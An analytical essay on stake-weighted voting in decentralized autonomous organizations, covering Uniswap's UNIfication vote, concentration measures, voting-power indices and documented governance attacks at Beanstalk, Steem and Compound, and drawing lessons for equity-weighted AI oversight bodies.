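# Stake-weighted voting, its capture, and what it implies for AI oversight bodies

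## What is stake-weighted voting, and what counts as capturing it?

Stake-weighted voting is any rule that gives the members of a body votes in proportion to what they own in it or have put into it. In many companies, a shareholder with a thousand shares has a thousand votes. Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and ran the global satellite network, gave its member states votes according to how much they used the system, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts. The largest public record of stake-weighted voting comes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote with tradable digital tokens and whose ballots anyone can read.

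Stake-weighted voting matters for AI because several proposals would allocate votes over advanced systems by equity, computing power or membership fee. One of the most concrete comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project of several countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with votes in proportion to equity and 52 per cent of them for the United States. In a body like that, the largest voters could also be the parties whose conduct most needs watching. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, found that decentralized governance has yet to see real adoption among mainstream AI developers. With so little direct experience in AI, the evidence has to come from DAOs.

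### One proposal from start to finish

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update only by agreement. It can also store programs, called smart contracts, which run as written and can hold funds. A token is a unit recorded on the ledger, and a governance token also gives its holder a vote. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), smart contracts hold the rules and the treasury, and holders of the governance token vote on what those contracts should do.

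Uniswap, an exchange built from smart contracts, is a useful example. Its DAO dates from September 2020, when Uniswap gave its governance token, UNI, to more than 250,000 addresses that had used the exchange (Han, Lee and Li, *A Review of DAO Governance*, 2025). The DAO does not run everything. A company, Uniswap Labs, was the main developer of the exchange's third version, and the DAO did not vote on it.

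In November 2025 the founder of Uniswap and two board members of the Uniswap Foundation, a non-profit that supports the exchange, asked UNI holders to switch on a fee that only their vote can activate (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025, *UNIfication Proposal*). Traders on the older pools paid 0.3 per cent, all of which went to the people who supply the exchange with tokens. Under the plan, those suppliers would get 0.25 per cent and the protocol 0.05 per cent. The protocol's share would be used to destroy ("burn") UNI, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. The plan would also burn 100 million UNI from the treasury and pay Uniswap Labs a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year.

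Uniswap's *Governance Process* (April 2026 version) describes the steps such a plan must go through. The proposers first post it on a public forum for at least seven days. Next is a non-binding five-day poll on Snapshot, a voting site that runs off the blockchain, where the plan needs 10 million UNI in favour. To start the binding vote, a proposer needs 1 million UNI in delegated votes, or a partner who has them.

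Newcomers often miss that UNI in a wallet has no vote until its owner delegates the voting power to an address, either their own or that of someone they trust (a delegate). Delegating does not move the tokens, and according to Uniswap's *Glossary*, the owner can change the assignment at any time.

The binding vote is on code. One line of the UNIfication payload sent 100 million UNI to an address from which nobody can retrieve them, another let a payment contract draw 40 million UNI over two years, and others redirected the exchange's fees. In the *UNIfication Proposal* forum thread, an independent reviewer simulated the code and reported that it worked as described, but pointed out that Labs could claim 5 million UNI on 1 January 2026 and had not yet signed its side of the services agreement. The research team L2BEAT compared the code with the published specification before voting in favour.

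Voting on Uniswap's UNIfication proposal ran from 19 to 25 December (The Block, 2025). The quorum, the minimum vote needed for a decision to count, is 40 million UNI, and only votes in favour count towards it. The result was more than 125 million UNI for and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). A two-day delay, called the timelock, then gave people a last chance to spot a problem. After that, anyone may trigger the code.

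### Why designers gave votes to stake

A country can give each citizen one vote because it keeps a register of citizens, but an open blockchain has no such register. Anyone can create new addresses for free without giving a name, so under a rule of one vote per address, someone could control every decision by creating the most addresses, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Counting tokens avoids this because splitting a holding doesn't change its total votes. For example, 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes whether they are in one wallet or spread across 100.

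Rules that reduce large holders' voting power can fail when holders split their tokens across wallets. Under the square-root rule that DAOs borrow from quadratic voting, a wallet with w tokens gets √w votes, so a wallet with 10,000 tokens gets only 100 votes. But a holder who spreads w tokens evenly over n wallets gets n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes. Splitting 10,000 tokens over 100 wallets brings 1,000 votes, and splitting them over 10,000 wallets brings 10,000, or one vote per token.

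Wallet fees don't remove the advantage of splitting tokens across wallets. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a holder who has a tokens, pays p once to set up the split, and pays c for each wallet. The best split leaves c tokens in each wallet and yields (a − p) / (2√c) votes, so the per-wallet fee affects how fast votes grow with a, but the growth is still linear. The paper also proves that whenever each extra wallet costs a fixed amount, any rule based only on wallet balances lets a splitter's votes grow at least in proportion to the tokens spent. Without identity checks, a rule meant to reduce the power of wealth therefore mostly reduces the power of honest members who keep their tokens in one wallet.

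The other reason is the belief that people with money at risk will decide carefully. Halaburda (2025), in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, describes vote weights as a way to reflect what each member has invested. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the same rationale but notes that wealthier participants may dominate. In an older version of the argument, from corporate finance, matching votes to ownership can raise a firm's value because the people who decide also bear the result.

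That holds only if voters still own the stake when the result arrives, and only if the stake is their main interest. Either condition can fail. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that one user of Aave, a lending platform, bought a large amount of its token to hold only during voting on two proposals, both harmful to the platform's stability. The user looked like a committed owner on the day of the vote, despite having no plan to keep the tokens afterward.

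Stake-weighted voting only partly resembles voting with company shares, as a comparison by Han and colleagues shows. Someone who wants to put a proposal to the shareholders of a US company must have held, for instance, $25,000 of its stock for a year and is limited to 500 words. Even if the proposal passes, it is usually only a request that the board can ignore. A DAO proposal that passes on the blockchain normally executes, and most DAOs have no board to decide whether to carry it out. Companies generally need a majority of voting shares for a quorum, while DAOs require less or, like the lending protocol MakerDAO, have no quorum. Shareholders learn the total only after the meeting, but anyone can watch a DAO's votes come in, so a large holder can wait to see how many votes are needed.

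### Choosing a policy and judging a case

UNIfication was a policy choice. Whether an exchange should keep 0.05 per cent of each trade for its token holders depends on what people want and what they expect to happen as a result. A holder who voted yes because they expected a burn to raise the price of UNI was using the vote much as its designers intended.

Adjudication, by contrast, means deciding a disputed fact or how a rule applies to a case. For example, an adjudicator might decide whether the event that triggers a contract's payout took place, or whether a member exceeded a limit it had agreed to. Such questions have an answer that does not depend on who is asking, even if it is hard to find.

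DAOs face disputes over facts because a blockchain program cannot access outside information without an oracle, a system that brings it in. Allen and colleagues note that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. When the source is wrong or ambiguous, somebody has to decide the answer, and some systems leave that decision to token holders.

The argument for stake-weighting can become an argument against it when the vote settles a dispute. In a policy vote, a stake in the body gives the voter a reason to care how the whole body fares. In a dispute, a voter may also have money on one side, and the more money there is, the stronger the pull towards that side, whatever the facts are. Someone outvoted on a fee can sell up or try again, but someone who loses to a corrupt ruling is denied something the rules had promised. A serious counterargument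 is that the voters' own tokens would lose value if the body became known for bad rulings. This holds when that loss is bigger than what the voters stand to gain from the case, which has to be checked each time.

The two jobs sometimes overlap. Choosing an oracle, or the people who can replace it, is a policy vote that shapes every later ruling. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a narrow group can control the selection of an oracle that is technically decentralized. Forethought's draft treaty separates the jobs on at least one point. Countries would vote by equity on matters such as when to deploy a model, but an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI.

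### Concentration and capture

Concentration means that few members hold most of the votes, which anyone with the ledger can measure. The simplest measure is the share held by the largest holder, or by the ten largest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the shares, so ten equal holders score 0.1 and a sole holder scores 1. Madhwal and colleagues add the Effective Quorum Coalition, the smallest number of top delegates whose combined votes reach the quorum. The DAOs they studied in October 2026 were highly concentrated on all of these measures, and the largest delegate held a median of about 42 per cent of delegated votes.

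Capture means that a narrow group steers a body's decisions to its own ends, against the body's purpose. The term describes conduct, and Madhwal and colleagues write that "These measures do not establish capture." A large delegate may vote independently, several large delegates need not coordinate, and a delegate who can fill a quorum alone may still lose the vote. The measures can also miss capture that did happen, because a bribe or a loan can gather votes for one ballot without changing long-term ownership, and because one owner may use several addresses.

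To call a proposal manipulated, they would want evidence about that proposal: a documented side payment, a trace of borrowed or temporarily delegated tokens tied to the vote, or a verified exploit of the procedure. This is a sensible standard of proof for any body that votes by stake. The 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a dollar-pegged token, easily meets it. Han and colleagues report that an attacker took out a $1 billion flash loan (a loan repaid within a single transaction), briefly held 67 per cent of the votes, and passed a proposal that drained $182 million.

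UNIfication does not meet the definition of capture. The founder of Labs co-wrote the proposal, almost nobody voted against it, and Labs got the budget. One forum commenter complained that the text read more like an announcement than an invitation to discuss. These facts could look suspicious, but they fit equally well with holders simply liking a plan to make their tokens scarcer. A claim of capture would need, for example, undisclosed payments to delegates, or proof that the beneficiaries' own votes carried the result and that other holders lost by it.

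Capture can happen outside the vote itself. Madhwal and colleagues trace exposure to capture through five stages, and a body can be exposed at one stage but not the next.

| Stage | What a narrow group could do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Keep rival proposals from reaching a vote | Well-supported proposals that stalled, and a record of who stopped them |
| Voting | Buy, borrow or bribe votes for one ballot | A payment, loan or brief delegation timed to the vote |
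| Thresholds | Fill the quorum alone, or withhold votes so that a rival plan falls short | Results that flip once the group's votes are added or removed |
| Execution | Hide harmful code in a harmless-looking proposal, or fail to carry out a result | A mismatch between text and code, or a decision that nobody enacted |
| Exceptional control | Stretch an emergency power to pause, cancel or replace | Interventions without an emergency, or ones that outlast it |

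*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that votes are systematically associated with an option's position on the ballot and with the choice of the ballot's author. This is weak evidence that either one steers voters, since authors may tend to back the popular option or list it first.

Clearer cases have occurred at the execution stage. Bennett and colleagues describe a May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the trail of crypto payments. The attacker submitted a copy of an earlier proposal with a hidden self-destruct routine and drained treasury funds. Checks like the ones outsiders ran on the UNIfication code are meant to catch this. For attacks at the voting stage, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* cites a study of 28 real attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers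 bought tokens on the open market, gained voting rights at once and took the entire treasury. A count of holdings made before the purchases would not have identified these attackers.

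## How few holders decide the votes?

A holder's share of a DAO's tokens understates how much that holder can decide, because most other holders do not vote. If one holder votes with 10 per cent of the tokens and total turnout is 15 per cent of the supply, that holder casts two thirds of the votes and decides the result alone. In general, a voter with a share s of the supply casts s/t of the votes when turnout is t, and outvotes everyone else combined when s is more than half of t.

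Real turnouts are usually lower than 15 per cent. Madhwal and colleagues averaged the votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals in each DAO, and the median DAO's average was 4.3 per cent of the token supply. At that turnout, a regular voter with a little over 2.15 per cent of the tokens has a majority of the votes. A newcomer would need just over 4.3 per cent, because their votes would be added to the existing ones. According to *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024), the votes cast at public companies in the United States usually come to 70 or 80 per cent of the shares, so a shareholder who regularly votes needs 35 to 40 per cent for a majority.

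### Votes are not power

Even with full turnout, a member's power does not rise in proportion to their votes. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if the member left, then dividing that count by the sum of the counts for all members.

If holders A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass, seven coalitions can pass it.

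| Coalition | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

A has five marks, B and C have three each, and D has one. A therefore has 5/12 of the power (about 42 per cent), B and C have 3/12 each, and D has 1/12. B has 50 per cent more votes than C, but the extra ten votes give it no more power, because C could take B's place without changing the result, whatever A and D do.

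If D now sells all ten votes to A, A has 50 of the 100 votes and nobody can win without A. A's power rises from 42 to 60 per cent. If A then buys one more vote from B, A wins every ballot alone. No coalition needs B or C, so their index is zero, even though B still has 29 votes. Anyone with more than half of the votes cast has all of the power. In the AGI project Forethought sketched, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so it would have all of the power on any question that a simple majority settles.

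A higher threshold does not always help smaller members. If the original four holders need two thirds of the votes, A gains a veto and holds half of the voting power, B has 3/10, and C falls from 3/12 to 1/10, the same as D.

The index is calculated as if every coalition were equally likely to form, which is a weakness. If B and C always vote together, they are in effect one holder with 50 votes, and A's share of the power drops from 42 per cent to 20 per cent, the same as D's. The index shows how much power the voting rule gives each holder, but somebody still has to find out which holders act together.

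### Tokens held, votes delegated, votes cast

Published figures on the concentration of voting power look inconsistent because they use different denominators. Some are shares of all tokens, some of the votes that holders have delegated, and some of the votes cast.

*Who to regulate?*, a working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in March 2026, starts with token holdings at four DAOs, Aave, MakerDAO, Uniswap and Ampleforth. In October 2022 between about 26,000 and 325,000 addresses held each governance token, but the hundred largest held more than 80 per cent in every case. The five largest held 36 per cent at MakerDAO, 47 per cent at Uniswap, 49 per cent at Aave and 57 per cent at Ampleforth. By May 2023 none of these top-five shares had changed by more than two percentage points.

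These numbers probably overstate how concentrated the voting is, at least at Uniswap. Addresses belonging to Uniswap held 43 per cent of all UNI in October 2022, and a treasury doesn't normally vote. The working paper could not separate treasury tokens from those of founders and developers, who can vote.

The results for the same DAOs differ when based on delegated votes. Born and colleagues compared the most active voters' votes with all delegated votes, and then with the circulating supply.

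| DAO | Share of supply that holders delegated | Top voters counted | Their share of delegated votes | Their share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | 5.0% | 20 | 96% | 4.8% |
| MakerDAO | 14.8% | 10 | 66% | 9.8% |
| Uniswap | 27.3% | 18 | 52% | 14.3% |

Ampleforth's top voters control 96 per cent of the delegated tokens but only 4.8 per cent of the total supply. The 96 per cent is closer to their share of the votes cast, because undelegated tokens mostly go unused in votes.

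Madhwal and colleagues have the widest recent data on delegated votes. They began with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a site for on-chain voting, and removed tests, duplicates and tokens without reliable market data. This left 54 DAOs, 52 of which had usable delegate records. On 5 October 2026, the median share of delegated votes was 42 per cent for the largest delegate, about 89 per cent for the five largest and about 98 per cent for the ten largest. In the median DAO, the two largest delegates together held more than half of the delegated votes. The largest delegate's share ranged from under 5 per cent in the most dispersed DAO to 100 per cent in the most concentrated.

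Only 25 of the 54 DAOs in the sample had finished a vote in the previous year, so a sceptic could say that the medians mostly describe abandoned projects. The sample also leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain.

The Effective Quorum Coalition is a partial measure of how few holders decide the votes. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate it for 38 DAOs, and in 24 of them the largest delegate could reach quorum alone. Among the DAOs that had voted recently, the proportion was similar, at 14 of 23. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated.

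A delegate who can reach quorum alone can lose only if enough others vote against them. A quorum is usually meant to stop a few people from deciding while everyone else is away, but in those 24 DAOs it can't stop the largest delegate from doing so.

### The 76.2 per cent figure

Cong and colleagues counted votes cast on proposals from 2020 to 2024 on Snapshot, the off-chain voting site. They kept the quarter of proposals with the most votes in each DAO, which left 2,988 proposals in 216 DAOs. Their most quoted result is that a small group controls 76.2 per cent of the votes, but people who quote it disagree about who is in that group.

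The confusion starts in the paper, whose abstract gives the 76.2 per cent to "blockvoters", defined as voters with more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal. The introduction and the results section give the same figure to the top tenth of voters on a proposal, and the results section has a separate figure for blockvoters, 75.7 per cent. The abstract is evidently wrong, and the 76.2 per cent is the top tenth's share.

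The two numbers are nearly equal, but they describe groups of very different sizes. An average proposal drew 2,369 voters, and a tenth of those is about 237 wallets. There can be at most 19 blockvoters, since each has over 5 per cent of the vote. The blockvoters' 75.7 per cent is therefore the more striking result, though it is less well known. The largest voter alone had 37.5 per cent on average.

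Cong and colleagues conclude that DAOs are more centralised than listed companies, but they compare shares of votes cast in DAOs with shares of all stock in companies. Their company figures come from an older study of American public firms, in which owners of at least 5 per cent together held 39 per cent of the stock and the largest shareholder held 26 per cent. If 75 per cent of a company's shares vote, including all those held by the large owners, these holdings become 52 per cent and about 35 per cent of the vote. The largest voter in a DAO, with 37.5 per cent, is then hardly more dominant than the largest shareholder in a company.

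The largest voter in a DAO has about the same sway as a company's largest shareholder, with about a tenth of the stake. Average turnout in the Snapshot sample was 6.3 per cent of circulating tokens, so 37.5 per cent of the votes was roughly 2.4 per cent of the tokens, though multiplying two averages gives only a rough figure. Some of those tokens may also belong to people who delegated them. This is a problem for the argument that votes should follow ownership because owners bear the results, since the largest voter bears very little of them.

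### Does concentration fade as a DAO grows?

Votes in DAOs show little sign of spreading out over time, though the founders of many DAOs expected them to. Cong and colleagues followed each DAO through its first 30 proposals and found that the top tenth's share of the votes started high and rose. So did the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one voter has everything. The course varies between DAOs. At the lending protocol Compound, the ranking of the top voters barely moved, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) always had more than twice the votes of the next largest voter. At Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, the leading voters' power shifted and grew.

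Size doesn't clearly reduce concentration either. Among the 28 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues could measure the market value of a token still in trade, more valuable DAOs had more delegates (a rank correlation of 0.55) and more token holders (0.61), but concentration had almost no relationship with value (−0.12). With only 28 cases, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so larger DAOs may still be less concentrated. Participation may also be falling. DL News, a crypto news outlet, reported that both proposals and voters fell sharply in several major DAOs in 2025.

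Some of the concentration dates from the initial distribution of tokens. Born and colleagues report that when Uniswap issued its token in 2020, 15 per cent went to users of the exchange, 40 per cent to the team, investors and advisers, and 45 per cent to the treasury. The team, investors and advisers therefore received almost three quarters of the tokens that did not go to the treasury.

### Rules that shrink the electorate

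Voting rules can concentrate power further, even those that DAOs adopted to make voting safer. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examined the contracts of 48 active DAOs with some of the largest treasuries on Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs, using token data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the top ten token holders had more than half of the voting power. The paper traces part of this concentration to registration, staking and delegation.

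Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register a wallet before voting with it, to exclude tokens such as those in the treasury or those that staff have yet to earn. On average, only 21 per cent of outstanding tokens, which leave out both of these groups, are registered. A holder who registered 5 per cent of the outstanding tokens would then have about 24 per cent of the registered votes. At UMA, whose token holders judge disputes on the prediction market Polymarket, about 27 per cent of all tokens are registered. In five DAOs, holders had been able to register unearned tokens despite the screening.

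How much blame the registration rule deserves depends on where the unregistered tokens are. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs hold more tokens than voters have registered. Many of these programs have no function for registering, so the rule makes holders choose between earning interest on a token and voting with it. But plenty of the other unregistered holders might not have voted even without the rule, and the paper doesn't separate them from the holders it stopped. Identity checks may also keep holders from registering. The lending protocol Goldfinch lets anyone hold its token but asks for identification before voting, and 0.43 per cent of its tokens are registered. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against losses, asks for identification before anyone can hold a token, and 72 per cent are registered. Checking identity before people can hold a token seems to work much better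 than checking before they vote, though it also keeps some people from holding tokens.

Staking is stricter, since holders must lock up their tokens to vote. It has worked as intended, in that none of the DAOs in the sample that use staking had suffered an attack by someone buying tokens just before a vote. But long locks can lead holders to give up their votes. At Curve, an exchange, voting power and a share of the profits both depend on how long a holder locks tokens, up to four years. Many holders want the profits without the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them and keeps the votes. Convex passes on the profits minus a fee and gives holders a substitute token they can sell at any time.

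Convex had 53 per cent of the voting power at Curve and 46 per cent at Frax, which uses the same kind of lock. Of two similar firms, StakeDAO had 57 per cent at Angle and Aura had 65 per cent at Balancer. By the Banzhaf index, an intermediary with more than half the votes has all the power under a simple majority, if it votes as a block. If its members can split its votes, the index overstates what any one person controls. Even so, in each of these four DAOs, around half or more of the votes went to a firm whose customers wanted to avoid a long commitment, under a rule meant to favour the most committed holders.

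Delegation has a weaker effect than either of these. In about 20 per cent of the DAOs, the top ten delegates held at least five percentage points more of the voting power than the top ten would have held by voting directly. The largest gap was 19.5 points, at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made almost no difference. It spread votes out in only one DAO, 0x, which lets a wallet divide its votes among several delegates. Delegation can also put the votes of absent owners to use, which helps because low turnout is dangerous. Indexed Finance, a small DAO, nearly lost its treasury to a hostile proposal because few people had noticed it. A member raised the alarm, and others voted it down at the last minute.

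### What wallet counts miss

All of these measures count addresses, so an owner with several addresses makes a DAO look less concentrated than it is. Born and colleagues corrected for this where they could. They combined nine addresses publicly labelled as Binance's and found that Binance, the largest crypto exchange, held about 10 per cent of all AAVE, Aave's token. This method works only for labelled addresses, and someone trying to hide a large position would avoid a label. Madhwal and colleagues did not try to match delegates to owners, so the largest owner's true share could be higher than the 42 per cent they report.

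Exchanges can also make ownership look more concentrated than it is. Most people who buy tokens on an exchange leave them there, in wallets the exchange controls. Binance's 10 per cent of AAVE may belong to many customers, and Born and colleagues could not tell how much of it, if any, was Binance's own.

Whether that matters depends on whether the exchange votes. In 2022 Binance registered a large holding of UNI to vote at Uniswap, then withdrew the registration after a public outcry and called it a mistake. At Lido, a staking service that has no registration step, Binance is the largest holder and could vote at any time. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* claims that Binance could guarantee results there, but gives no vote share to support this. The claim would be true only if Binance held more tokens than everyone else who voted combined,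 which is possible at the usual turnouts. Ownership of such tokens is also legally unsettled. In the bankruptcies of the crypto firms Celsius and FTX, courts treated customers as unsecured creditors, more like people who had lent their tokens than people who had stored them.

The top voters' identities are the hardest information to recover. Born and colleagues tried to identify the 68 top voters of the four DAOs through web searches, governance forums, code repositories, social media and a commercial tracing tool. In the sample up to December 2022, 37 per cent could not be identified from public sources, and in the sample for the following months, 46 per cent could not. An outsider cannot check whether two of these unidentified voters are the same person, or whether any of them stood to gain from the proposals they decided.

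## How do large holders turn votes into control, and whom does it serve?

Turnout in DAOs is usually so low that a few per cent of the tokens can win a vote. Most large holders probably never use that power against the other members, but some have, and outsiders have been able to work out how because the votes are on public ledgers. The methods differ mainly in how the holder gets the votes, which can be through a loan, from customers' accounts, on the open market or by paying other voters. A large holder can also gain an advantage before voting starts by writing the ballot.

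### Borrowing votes for one transaction

Beanstalk, which issued the dollar-pegged token Bean, gave people voting power as soon as they deposited assets with it. An emergency function could carry out a proposal after 24 hours if two thirds of the votes backed it.

The attacker published a proposal and waited the 24 hours before taking out a flash loan of about $1 billion. On 17 April 2022, in a single transaction, the attacker deposited the loan, voted, moved the protocol's assets to their own address and repaid the lender. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) counts more than 20 operations in that transaction. Emptying the account took 13 seconds, according to Fortune (2022).

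Published figures for the Beanstalk attack differ on both the votes and the money. Han and colleagues report a 67 per cent share, which is roughly what the attacker needed, but according to the security firm Halborn, the attacker had 79 per cent. The analytics company PeckShield estimated the loss at $182 million, including 36 million of Beanstalk's own Bean tokens, and the attacker's net gain at $80 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, put the theft at about $77 million, counting only assets other than Beanstalk's own.

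Beanstalk's one-day delay failed because it applied to the proposal and not to the voting power. Anyone could read the proposal during that day, but most of the votes that would pass it did not exist yet. The attacker then used a loan to get about four fifths of the votes. One reason for weighting votes by stake is that owners bear the results of their decisions, but the attacker had no stake left after repaying the loan.

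Beanstalk's token votes are no longer binding. Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures* explains that holders now vote off the blockchain and that any five of nine keyholders can change the contracts' code. One keyholder, known as Publius, picks the other eight, who are anonymous. The document describes the arrangement as temporary and warns that nothing guarantees the keyholders will do what the token holders voted for.

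### Voting with customers' tokens

Steem is a blockchain built around social media. Its holders lock up tokens to elect "witnesses", who run the servers that produce new blocks, and the top 20 witnesses in effect decide which version of the software the network runs. In 2020 the founder of TRON, another blockchain, bought Steemit Inc., the company behind Steem, along with its large holding of Steem tokens. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (2024) calls this the most notable takeover of its kind.

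Steem's community feared how Steemit's new owner, TRON, would use its votes, so on 24 February it adopted a software change that disabled the voting power of the tokens TRON and Steemit held. The Steemit side responded on 2 March with the help of the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, which together locked up more than 42 million tokens for voting, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. With that stake, it voted out all 20 leading witnesses and installed software that restored the company's votes. One voter then dominated nearly the whole witness committee for months.

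CryptoSlate's *Big exchanges conduct a "hostile takeover" of Steem blockchain following TRON acquisition* reported that the exchanges voted with their depositors' tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested this might be the first clear instance of a "de facto bribe attack on coin voting". But a bribe requires a payment, and the votes alone don't prove there was one.

TRON's founder had a real grievance, because the February change had taken votes away from tokens he had paid for. The exchanges are harder to defend. Their customers had deposited tokens to trade or store them and carried the risk if Steem's price fell, but the exchanges chose the witnesses.

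Exchanges still hold enough customer deposits to decide votes elsewhere. They held 16 per cent of Aave's tokens and 19 per cent of Ampleforth's, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, a report on the working paper by Born and colleagues. If Aave's turnout matched the median DAO's 4.3 per cent, exchanges voting as a group would outvote everyone else by almost four to one. In *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) warn that any holder of idle tokens can delegate them to itself and start a proposal at once. They found that in many DAOs with delegated voting, at least one holder has enough idle tokens to take over.

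### Buying votes when few people vote

The best-documented purchase of votes took place in 2024 at Compound, a lending protocol. A large holder known as Humpy proposed three times to move some of the DAO's own COMP tokens into an investment product named goldCOMP. The people behind the product, not the DAO, controlled the wallet that managed it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the votes.

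| Proposal | Published | COMP to be moved | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May 2024 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279 | 15 July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | 24 July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Proposal 289 asked for more than five times as much as the other proposals and won by 48,555 votes. Supporters cast 563,591 of the votes in favour in the last 34 minutes. This tactic, called vote sniping, leaves opponents almost no time to respond.

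The votes came from 29 addresses. Before late March 2024 those addresses held a total of 853 COMP, and none had ever taken part in Compound's governance. Over the next four months they built up about 682,000 COMP, most of it through four exchanges. Members of Compound's forum had noticed some of the buying but suspected that the buyers held about 325,000. Anyone who trusted that estimate could reasonably have expected the 578,664 votes that defeated the previous proposal to be enough to defeat this one.

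Humpy's proposal was a raid on Compound's treasury, and he borrowed 118,089 of the tokens from Compound's own lending business. If the 29 addresses voted all their tokens, these loans decided the result, because without them the proposal would have had about 564,000 votes and lost.

Pahari and colleagues partly blame apathy, writing that fewer people opposed each successive proposal. Their own vote counts don't quite support this, since opposition fell between May and mid-July but then rose by about 55,000 votes when Proposal 289 came up. They have a point about the result, though, because the 710,978 votes that defeated the first proposal in May would also have beaten the third.

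Compound had nobody who could veto the proposal once it had passed. Opponents responded with a proposal to give control of the timelock, the contract that carries out approved proposals, to a wallet run by a small group. The two sides then agreed to cancel both proposals. In return, Compound promised a staking programme that would pay COMP holders part of the protocol's profits. A proposal to appoint someone with a veto followed on 10 August and passed with 1,398,783 votes to none.

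Whether this was capture depends partly on how one interprets goldCOMP. Humpy presented it as an investment, and the purchases broke none of Compound's rules. But the buyers spread their tokens, some of them borrowed, over 29 addresses and voted too late for others to respond, which is hard to explain if they expected most holders to like the plan. The attempt failed to secure the 499,000 COMP but led to a promise of payments to all COMP holders, and the 29 addresses would have been among the largest recipients if they kept their tokens.

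Attempts like this often fail. Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks, including ten in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Pahari and colleagues found that five of those ten failed, so the common description of all ten as successful treasury raids is wrong. In each failure, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But a veto is not enough if nobody is watching. Yuan Finance, one of the DAOs that lost, had someone with a veto who did not use it.

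The conditions at Compound were not unusual. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that only four had rules that hinder last-minute voting, while 15 had no veto or other outside check. Seven, including Uniswap, shared every weakness that the buyers used at Compound.

### Paying for votes without buying the tokens

Someone who buys tokens to win a harmful vote still owns them when the price falls. Paying other holders for their votes avoids this problem, and those holders have little reason to refuse. A person with 0.001 per cent of the tokens will almost never change a result, so even a small payment is worth more to them than the vote. If enough holders reason this way, the proposal passes and they all lose more than they were paid.

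In September 2021, a proposal to take control of the treasury at Venus, a lending protocol, won a majority of the registered votes. Its backers had offered supporters rewards that Feichtinger and colleagues valued at $29 million. The treasury survived because the holder of the veto power overruled the majority and cancelled the proposal. Payments for votes can also be entirely open, as at Curve, where holders give up their votes to Convex in exchange for income.

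*Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights* (Rossello, Balietti and colleagues, 2026) separates the price of a vote from the price of the token that carries it. It uses the record date, the moment at which a DAO checks how many tokens each voter holds. Tokens bought just before and just after that moment are the same except that only the earlier ones carry a vote on the proposal, so the difference in their prices is the price of the vote.

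The prices come from trading pools on an older version of Uniswap. Each pool holds two tokens, and its program keeps the product of their quantities constant. If a pool contains x governance tokens and y units of ETH, the currency of Ethereum, buying q governance tokens costs yq / (x − q) before fees. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 ETH in the pool just before the record date, buying 1,000 tokens costs 10.10 ETH. If some people sell just afterwards and the pool moves to 100,503 tokens and 995 ETH, the same purchase costs 10.00 ETH. The difference of about 0.1 ETH, or 1 per cent of the price of the tokens, is the value of the 1,000 votes.

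Rossello and colleagues used this method to price more than 230,000 votes. Voters who opposed the status quo were willing to pay 14 per cent more than those who supported it. The gap was 8.3 per cent on proposals about new features and 32 per cent on partnerships. A 10 per cent rise in expected turnout went with a 16 per cent fall in the average price, which fits the idea that people pay for votes when they think the votes will decide something.

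The price also depended on how likely a voter was to decide the vote. Voters who kept dissenting on cybersecurity proposals were willing to pay more than others, and the gap widened as their chance of deciding the vote grew. Persistent dissenters on business strategy were willing to pay less than others, but more when they were likely to decide the vote. So a low average price doesn't show that votes are cheap for a large holder in a close contest.

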